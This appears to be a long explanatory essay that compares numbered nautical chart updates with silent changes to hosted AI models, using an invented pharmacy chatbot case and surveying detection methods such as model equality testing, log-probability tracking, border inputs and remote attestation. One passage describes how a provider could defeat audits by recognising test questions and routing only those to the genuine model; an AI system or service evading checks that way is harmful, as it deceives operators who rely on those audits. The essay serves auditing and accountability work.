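| Event | File ending | Edition | Update | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chart | .000 | 1 | 0 | 4 January 1995 |
| First update | .001 | 1 | 1 | 21 January 1995 |
| Thirty-first update | .031 | 1 | 31 | 5 September 1995 |
| Re-issue | .000 | 1 | 31 | 10 September 1995 |
| Thirty-second update | .032 | 1 | 32 | 23 October 1995 |
| New edition | .000 | 2 | 0 | 1 December 1995 |
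| First update to the new edition | .001 | 2 | 1 | 29 April 1996 |

The re-issue contains the first 31 updates and nothing new. A ship that installs it in September has the same chart as one that has applied all 31 files since January, and both need update 32 next. A new edition contains information that was not in any update, so the count starts again from zero. Two ships can compare their charts over the radio by reading out their edition and update numbers.

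Under the specification, the office announces a new edition by sending an update file that contains no chart data, only an edition number one higher than the ship's current one. An edition number of zero cancels the chart. The catalogue that accompanies the files gives a checksum for each, a number calculated from the file's contents. The ship's computer repeats the calculation, and a different result means the file changed on the way.

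The chart system on the bridge logs each update and when it was applied, and must keep that log until a new edition replaces the chart. IMO also requires the system to let the navigator display an update, read what changed, and confirm that it has loaded. Nobody aboard should be able to alter the official data. Corrections the navigator adds by hand must look different on screen from the official ones.

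So the navigator no longer makes most of the corrections but can find out exactly which ones the chart has. When a provider silently changes a model, the user doesn't make the change and gets no record of it. In the invented case, the change would not have been silent if the provider had labelled its edit "halyard-3-2026-03-02, update 4", dated it 10 July and described the effect, even if the pharmacy had no chance to refuse it.

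The pharmacy would still have to trust the provider's log or find a technical way to check it, because a hosted model stays on the provider's computers and its log would too. On a ship, the chart update is a file on board and the log is in a machine on the bridge.

### What NOAA lost along with its editions

Even hydrographic offices had trouble keeping editions clear once updating became easy. From the 1850s, NOAA's Coast Survey collected changes to each chart for one, five or ten years, then printed a new edition, and mariners replaced their copies.

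After the government stopped printing charts in 2014, NOAA began updating its charts continuously and releasing the updated versions every week. NOAA's *New update information service makes decisions easier* explains that the agency did not call these weekly versions new editions because many commercial mariners have to carry the latest edition and would have had to buy charts constantly.

The result was a mild form of the problem with AI models, because a chart's contents could change while its edition stayed the same. Some changes were non-critical and never appeared in a notice, so a navigator who had applied every notice could still have a different chart from someone who had bought a new copy. NOAA still published dangers in the notices, but navigators could no longer easily tell when a chart needed replacing.

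To make up for this, NOAA built a web map that showed each week's changes, with red dots for critical ones and brown outlines for the rest. It also wrote an algorithm to identify charts that had changed enough to need a new edition. A former NOAA surveyor commented under the announcement that the map was "rather laborious", because users had to check it one week at a time. She preferred an older page, which listed all the changes to a chart since a given edition. She had a point, because a list of changes is much more useful when it starts from a version the reader has.

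NOAA later began updating its electronic charts every weekday instead of weekly. According to WorkBoat, these updates include critical corrections and the results of routine surveys. NOAA kept numbering the updates. It still issues a complete new edition of a cell when there is a significant change, such as a new survey or a realigned channel, and sometimes just because many updates have accumulated.

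An AI provider that changes its system several times a month could adopt both of NOAA's reasons for a new edition. It would publish a complete new system card after retraining the model or after, say, 30 smaller numbered changes. Operators could then start from a recent card instead of piecing together a year of log entries. No AI company appears to have proposed this adaptation of NOAA's practice.

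### When the chart was right and the screen was wrong

Numbered files don't help if the software that draws the chart leaves something out. In December 2010, IMO's *Operating Anomalies Identified Within ECDIS* told governments that some electronic chart systems had faults in their displays and alarms. It said that inspections of charts on a small number of systems had found these faults, and that there could be more. It asked governments to collect reports from ships and keep the reporters' identities confidential. A radio warning from the same year, reprinted in IHO's *ENC/ECDIS Data Presentation and Performance Check for Ships*, said that some systems might on rare occasions "fail to display a navigationally significant feature".

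To find out which systems were affected, the IHO released two charts of imaginary waters in late 2011. Navigators loaded them and compared the screen with an instruction sheet. By the end of January, almost 400 ships had replied, using systems from 15 of the roughly 25 manufacturers. IHO (2012) wrote that few of these ships seemed to have a system that passed every check.

A safety notice in March was a little more reassuring. Marine Link (2012) reported that about a third of the systems appeared to work as expected, and another third showed all significant underwater features but did not always use the right danger symbol. Most of the remaining third failed to show some of these features in the standard display mode.

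In July 2012, IMO's *Operating Anomalies Identified Within ECDIS* listed 16 kinds of fault in electronic chart systems. Some early systems ignored the start and end dates of traffic schemes, so they showed old and new schemes together. One manufacturer's older software failed to show certain wrecks in any mode, and the only advice was to use paper charts. A ship with that software could have received the notice of a wreck, loaded the update and had a perfect log, but still had no wreck on the screen. A faulty filter or server setting can likewise cause a hosted AI model to give faulty output, even when its weights are exactly the ones the provider tested.

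The marine authorities treated the faulty displays themselves as hazards. They used Notices to Mariners and radio to warn ships about the worst model, which set a precedent for notices about an instrument rather than the sea.

Repairing the software was harder. By September 2012, the IHO had results from nearly 900 installations, and IHO (2012) concluded that most systems sold before 2009 needed an upgrade. The maker of the worst model offered a free patch and tried to contact every user, but manufacturers often lost touch with ships that had changed owners. One manufacturer had gone out of business, and another no longer supported its old systems. Shipowners had no obligation to upgrade equipment already at sea and no easy way to learn that a new version existed.

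Hosted AI has an advantage here. A provider can repair a fault for every customer within hours, including those who never read their e-mail, and requiring each operator's consent first would sacrifice that advantage. However, the software in the old displays changed only when someone aboard changed it. If nobody had, a navigator who ran the IHO's check on Monday could still rely on the result on Friday.

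Even the IHO's check was valid only for particular versions. A later edition of the chart symbols made it invalid, according to The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS Safety Notice*, and newer approval tests replaced it. Everyone could see when the check stopped being valid because the symbols had an edition number.

### A reef eight miles out of place

The loss of the USS *Guardian*, a US Navy minesweeper, is probably the closest maritime parallel to a chart being redrawn in the chart room. The ship ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Philippines on 17 January 2013. The reef broke the ship's keel, but the crew abandoned ship without loss of life.

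NGA had put the reef in the wrong place on the digital chart the crew was using. According to letters from the agency's director, described in Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy* (2013), the older charts of the area included "phantom islands", and the agency used satellite images to correct them. One image had the wrong location attached, so an update meant to correct the chart misplaced a real reef on it. Chartier (2013), then the director of NGA's maritime safety office, gives the error as 7.7 nautical miles in *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead* and dates the faulty image to 2009.

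In 2011 NGA received survey data with the correct position. It corrected its general digital chart, which covers a large area at a small scale, but not the more detailed coastal chart. For more than a year, a ship with every update installed still had the wrong position on its coastal chart. As far as the published accounts show, nobody intended to hide the error. The ship's update log could not have revealed it, because NGA had not issued the correction as an update to the coastal chart.

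The crew did have other evidence. Military Times (2013) reported that the captain knew the general chart put the ship's track straight over a reef, but the coastal chart had it passing a few miles clear. He believed the coastal chart, and later told investigators that "it is well known that general charts are inaccurate". People on the bridge also reported flashes from the reef's lighthouse, but the watch kept relying on GPS and the electronic chart. The ship then struck almost exactly where the general chart had the reef. U.S. Pacific Fleet blamed a "lack of leadership" for the crew's disregard of such cues.

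So the fourth premise held. The lighthouse was in the right place whatever the chart showed, and a crew that had stopped to ask why its charts disagreed would very likely have saved the ship. The captain's preference for the more detailed chart was generally sensible, but it was a bad way to choose between charts that disagreed about a reef.

Operators may have a similar habit of trusting the newest model. Hatherley points out that when the latest version contradicts an earlier one, its answer isn't necessarily better. He also cites experiments in which people working with an AI system did much worse after an update, until they had learned the new version's strengths and weaknesses. If the dose a chatbot gives differs from the reference book or from its own answer last month, the pharmacy should find out why before deciding which to believe.

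NGA broadcast a radio warning about the area and posted a corrected file within about a week. Good records also let it review its whole digital portfolio of 3,731 chart libraries. Staff identified the 798 that used imagery, narrowed these to 81 for closer review, and found significant errors in seven, one in the Sulu Sea and six off Chile. An AI provider that discovered a bad filter update could search the same way for every product that shared the filter, but only if it had recorded where it deployed the filter.

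### Reasons for keeping quiet

Providers have some legitimate reasons not to announce every change immediately. One is urgency, since a provider should stop a dangerous fault before writing the notice, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's sycophancy. But an emergency justifies waiting hours or perhaps a day to tell customers, not a month.

Providers also want to protect trade secrets, such as the wording of hidden instructions or how they divide work among their servers. Operators mostly don't need these. The pharmacy needs to know that the model has asked for a patient's age less often since 10 July, but it doesn't need to see the hidden sentence that caused the change. Hydrographic offices also have commercial secrets of a sort. The S-57 specification lets them encrypt chart data to prevent unauthorised use, but it doesn't exempt encrypted charts from numbering.

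The best argument for silence is that a notice can help attackers. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, show the argument's strength and limits. The worse flaw let an outsider run commands on a website's server without logging in. An attacker could send a specially constructed form that made PHP run out of memory at a chosen moment, and PHP then carried on with half-built data.

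Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, gives the dates. The team opened its confidential advisory on 27 August and worked from September to 18 October on a fix that touched 390 files. The people who knew were supposed to say nothing until Thursday 22 October. On the 20th, screenshots leaked and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the fixes on the 21st, a day early.

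For a day, website owners had to rely on rumours. The rumoured severity was about right, but the most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that related only to the other, lesser-known flaw. PHP's advisory listed removing the memory limit as the first stopgap, but Daubois found that advice in none of the write-ups he read. PHP could hardly have published it in September, though, because it would probably have shown attackers where to look.

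*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the patches came out, which partly supports the case for secrecy. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it, and every website that hasn't installed it is exposed. But the first attempt came on 17 October, three days before the leak, so at least one attacker seems to have known about the flaw while secrecy kept it from the websites' owners.

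When the PHP fixes arrived, many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell that it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). They could at least look for a version number, such as 8.4.27 for anyone on PHP 8.4.

### A number first, the details later

The argument about attackers is weaker for hosted models than for PHP. PHP's developers could not install the fix on other people's servers, so publishing it started a race between attackers and the people running those servers. A provider can usually repair its own service for all customers first and publish afterwards, when most of the danger has passed. But if a cloud host is still running the old version, the provider should wait for the host to update before publishing. And some weaknesses have no complete fix,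 such as wording that bypasses a model's safety filter, which the provider might never publish.

None of this requires an unnumbered change. Both PHP flaws already had numbers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities when the details leaked, and a number by itself is no use to an attacker. A provider could similarly issue a numbered notice on the day of a change and fill in the rest later. An invented example might read:

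> **18/26.** Update 4 to snapshot halyard-3-2026-03-02 changed its behaviour on 10 July 2026 at 14.00 UTC. The update is a security fix, and details will follow by 10 August. Operators should rerun their tests. The previous notice was 17/26.

That is enough for the pharmacy to know its earlier tests are out of date, which is most of what it needs. If a customer later complains about an answer from 11 July, the pharmacy also knows which version to ask the provider about.

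The notice could help an attacker who had saved the model's answers from before 10 July, since comparing them with new ones could reveal what had changed. For an especially sensitive fix, the provider could list the notice's number as "reserved" for a few days, with no date or snapshot. Operators would know less, but they could see that a notice was missing and ask about it.

The provider would need a deadline for publishing the details, or it could write "details to follow" and never supply them. An outside body such as the CERT Coordination Center could hold the full text from the first day. The provider could not then rewrite its account after learning how much harm the change had done, and the outside body could publish the text if the deadline passed.

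All of this assumes a provider that wants to keep honest records but has a reason to delay. A provider that wants to hide a change can decline to issue a numbered notice, and the sequence will have no gap. At sea, someone would eventually hit the shoal or see the buoy in the wrong place, but the pharmacy would have to notice the change in the model's answers and show that its own software was not the cause.

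## How an operator can tell which model is being served

A navigator can read an electronic chart's edition and update number on the screen. The pharmacy's nearest equivalent is the model name returned with each answer. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the provider fills in that name itself, so it is weak evidence of which model produced the answer.

### Pinned snapshots and content hashes

The simplest precaution is pinning, which means calling a dated snapshot instead of an alias. The operator then keeps the same model when the provider points the alias at a newer one. Operators still need to check the host's documentation, because some hosts also redirect requests for older model names. Groq, for example, automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer versions.

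A content hash is harder to misuse than a pinned name, which is only a label. Like an electronic chart's checksum, the hash is calculated from the files themselves, so altering even one character changes it. The host Replicate identifies each version of a model by such a hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical to the ones tested. They found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

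A ship's crew can check the chart file on board, but Replicate's customer receives only answers and has to trust that Replicate runs the version it names.

A hash also covers only the files that went into it. If the provider of halyard-3-2026-03-02 had published a hash of the model's weights, its July edit to the hidden instructions would not have changed that hash. Neither would a stricter overdose filter, or a router that sent long questions to a smaller model. The provider could hash the weights, instructions, filters and routing rules together, and publish the result without revealing any of them. Any edit to them would change the combined hash. No provider in the sample publishes a combined hash.

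### Why asking the model doesn't work

The pharmacy could ask the chatbot which model it is, but the answer may be wrong. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested this with four open models, whose weights anyone can download. The answers usually gave the correct family and developer, but were reliable about size or numerical precision less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction could usually change the answer to Meta's Llama.

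Comparing answers word for word also fails. The researchers put 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with each model set to choose the most likely token every time. The answers never matched exactly. Chips and software round numbers differently, and a busy server processes requests in batches. Either can change which word a model chooses when two are almost equally likely. A useful test therefore has to check whether the answers differ more than an unchanged model's would.

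### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers from a reference model and from the service, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. For an open model, the reference can be the tester's own copy. The pharmacy has no copy of halyard, so its reference would have to be answers it saved in March, before it had any reason for suspicion.

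The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = (average match within the old answers) + (average match within the new answers) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

Suppose two old answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates the distance, say 1,000 times. If only three shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

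The researchers tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts and collecting about 10 answers to each, with at most 50 tokens per answer. They altered the models by lowering their numerical precision or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With false alarms held to 5 per cent, the test's median detection rate was 77.4 per cent.

In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses customers' software uses to reach a model, for four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints served something measurably different from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company.

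The test needs only text, so it works on almost any service, but it is less reliable for small or partial changes. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a model's answers with answers from a lower-precision copy, detection fell to about 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and warned that passing it does not certify faithful service. A pass applies only to the prompts tested.

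### A single letter, sent every hour

Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the chosen word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the method averages each candidate's value over several requests. It then computes the average absolute difference between the old and new values and applies the same kind of shuffling test.

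A meaningless letter is enough because retraining usually alters all of a model's weights, which changes its response to nearly any input. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, some of them changed only slightly. They scored each method by how often a changed model looked more different than an unchanged one; guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, and the same checks would cost $146.

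They also monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open models. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A provider can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The test uses only the first token, so it can miss a change that makes answers end sooner. It would also miss a new filter that blocks only questions about overdoses, because the letter "x" sent in the test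 would not trigger it.

### Prompts on the border

A later method gets similar sensitivity from text alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. When two tokens are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and the answer varies between requests. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

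The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if one token is the single most likely, but grows without limit for almost any small change if two or more tokens are tied for most likely.

To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers. The tester then chooses five, sends each 50 times to establish a baseline, and sends each three more times at every check. Several prompts are needed because a single one could give matching answers by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, but it will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

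On altered open models, this method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that used only text scored 0.61 at the same cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 live endpoints, this method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. An operator that had missed the changelog entry could have detected the switch by sending the endpoint 15 very short questions.

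The researchers found border inputs on at most 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched. Two models on Amazon's Bedrock had hidden reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. The study also left out expensive endpoints, so its success rate may not hold for the models that many businesses use.

### Substitution in some of the answers

All these tests are weaker evidence if the provider is trying to cheat. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They concluded that no software test was both widely usable and robust against a provider determined to cheat.

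Later work has improved detection of partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings and use the results as a fingerprint. Their audit estimates what share of requests go to another model, and a small pilot determines how many questions the audit needs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a similar approach on 16 models from ten families. But honest hosts run the same model in different ways, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor with only one reference set-up can mistake a legitimate difference for substitution.

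These audits are mostly meant to detect resellers that pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. They would be less useful for detecting halyard's July edit, which changed the instructions around the model but not the model itself. An outside monitor also cannot replace the pharmacy's own tests, because if the provider tries a new version on 5 per cent of accounts, the monitor's account will probably not be one of them. The pharmacy has to test through the account that its customers' questions use, if the provider's terms allow testing.

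### How many questions are enough

The pharmacy mostly wants to know whether answers about medicines have changed. It could save a set of typical dose questions with the answers from March, then ask the same questions later and compare the answers.

Suppose a change visibly affects 0.5 per cent of relevant prompts. A question chosen at random has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it, and the chance that 500 independent questions all miss it is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the change at least once, the pharmacy needs 598 questions, the smallest whole number *n* for which 0.995ⁿ is at most 0.05.

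| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 500 questions miss the change | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost none | 59 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 78% | 5,990 |

The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of the relevant ones. If only a tenth of the pharmacy's test set concerned the affected subject, the share would drop from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, and 500 questions would probably miss the change. The questions must also be independent, because 50 rewordings of one question about ibuprofen provide much less evidence than 50 different questions.

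The calculation's weakest assumption is that an unchanged model would give the same answer again, so that any difference is a real change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, reran two unchanged models with the questions grouped into different batches. About 0.7 per cent of one model's multiple-choice answers changed, and 0.95 per cent of the other's. At the lower rate, 598 questions would produce about four accidental differences alongside the three real ones. The pharmacy should therefore ask each question several times in March to learn how much the answers normally vary, because the March system may not exist later.

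Asking the same 500 questions every night adds little, because if the change affected none of them on Monday, it will affect none on Tuesday. A bank of 3,000 saved questions, asked 500 at a time over six nights, would almost certainly include some that the change affects. Varying the questions would also make the tests harder for a provider to recognise.

### When a difference is harmless

A statistical alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. In the log-probability study, one of the 37 suspected changes, at the host Chutes, altered how the returned tokens were written but not their probabilities. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens. A pharmacy that switched off its chatbot in response would have needlessly inconvenienced its customers.

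Larger differences are also a poor guide to danger. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of services were far apart on this measure but almost equally bad at the task, because they failed in different ways. A model that stops asking for a patient's age may otherwise write much as before, and a test of general similarity could easily miss the change.

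After an alarm, the pharmacy should rerun the dose tests in its register and check the answers against a reference book. If the answers are still correct, it can record the change and carry on. If any are wrong, it has evidence for a hazard report, including roughly when the fault began. Frequent testing needs a stricter threshold, because an hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would give more than 400 false alarms a year. The log-probability study flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

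### Declaring where a change will act

So far the operator has had to discover a change and work out what it affects. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer should commit itself in advance. Before training an update, it defines a "declared change envelope", the set of questions on which the model's answers may change. It publishes a hash of the definition, so it can't redraw the boundary after seeing the results. After training, it runs the old and new models on the same questions and measures what they call leakage:

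leakage = the share of questions outside the envelope on which the model's decision changes

The test can use ordinary customer questions because nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. It is like a port announcing the limits of its dredging work and then surveying the channel outside them. The provider would need to publish the definition itself for operators, because the pharmacy couldn't tell from a hash alone which answers to expect to change.

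Their experiments show why a stated purpose isn't enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 2,000 medical exam questions and declared medicine as the envelope. The update changed 22.1 per cent of the model's medical answers, but also 9.9 per cent of its other answers. Only a third of the changed answers were medical. The paper describes the effect as silently rewriting a tenth of the model's legal answers.

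This update switched 7.7 per cent of the model's answers outside medicine between right and wrong, but an ordinary accuracy test would have shown only the net gain of 1.1 percentage points. A law firm using the model would have gained some correct answers and lost others, with no reason to expect either change from a medical update.

Also training the new model to imitate the old one's decisions on unrelated questions reduced leakage. The medical update's leakage fell to 3.3 per cent, or 1.4 per cent with a stronger setting, though the update lost part of its small medical gain. With this extra training, six medical, legal and policy updates to two models were certified as leaking less than 5 per cent after 200 to 1,750 questions. None of the comparable updates without it could be certified.

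A tester who sees no changes in 149 questions can rule out leakage above 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. But developers tend to check results as they come in and stop when the results look good. In a simulation, a developer who recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five questions wrongly passed 33 per cent of updates that leaked exactly 2 per cent. The paper's main test remains valid however often the developer checks the results, but it needs 451 questions.

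This kind of certificate has limited use. In open-ended conversation, regrouping the requests changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's replies, so no update could pass. Most of what a pharmacy chatbot writes therefore can't be certified, although its choice between answering a customer and referring them to a pharmacist might qualify. An average can also hide damage concentrated in one area. An update meant to edit 400 facts changed only 5.3 per cent of answers outside its envelope, but about 90 per cent of those to closely related statements. Children's doses would therefore need a separate test. Usama and Qadir warn against reading "certified" as "safe".

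Regulators already accept some changes that companies declare in advance. The AI Act has an exemption for planned changes, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify future modifications. With an envelope, regulators could check that an update did only what its maker had declared.

### Proof from the machine

An operator that doesn't want to rely on the provider's word or on statistics needs evidence from the server itself. Remote attestation provides this using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this extends to AI servers, where the processor and the graphics chip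 each produce signed evidence, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after the evidence passes the checks.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how to include a secret model in the signed evidence. The server's code, which anyone can inspect, calculates a hash of the secret weights and adds it to that evidence. An auditor's program, running in a similar protected environment, tests the same weights and certifies their score. The paper's example tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text, but the score could equally come from a test on children's doses. The pharmacy could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model answering its customers was the one that passed.

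Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 chip with and without protection. Protection reduced output by 15 per cent with a single request, but by just under 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports almost no slowdown for a 70-billion-parameter model. Apple already uses attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service, which *From Models to Services* (2026) gives as an example of a production system.

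According to the same paper, the decisive limit is that customers can verify a service only if the provider lets them. In attestation, the hardware measures what the server loads at launch, so it misses hidden instructions that arrive later unless the designers include them in the measurement. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

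A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a provider show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. But the most efficient full system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce the proof as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. The system also proves a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which sometimes gives a different answer from the normal version. When that happens, even an honest provider can't produce a proof.

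The paper also rejects signed receipts, because a receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. That objection is fair if the provider is cheating, but many of the changes that surprise operators come from companies that aren't trying to deceive anyone. If halyard's provider had automatically attached a receipt to each answer, with a hash of the weights, instructions and filters in use, the hash would have changed on 10 July, and the pharmacy's software could have flagged the change at the first answer that afternoon.
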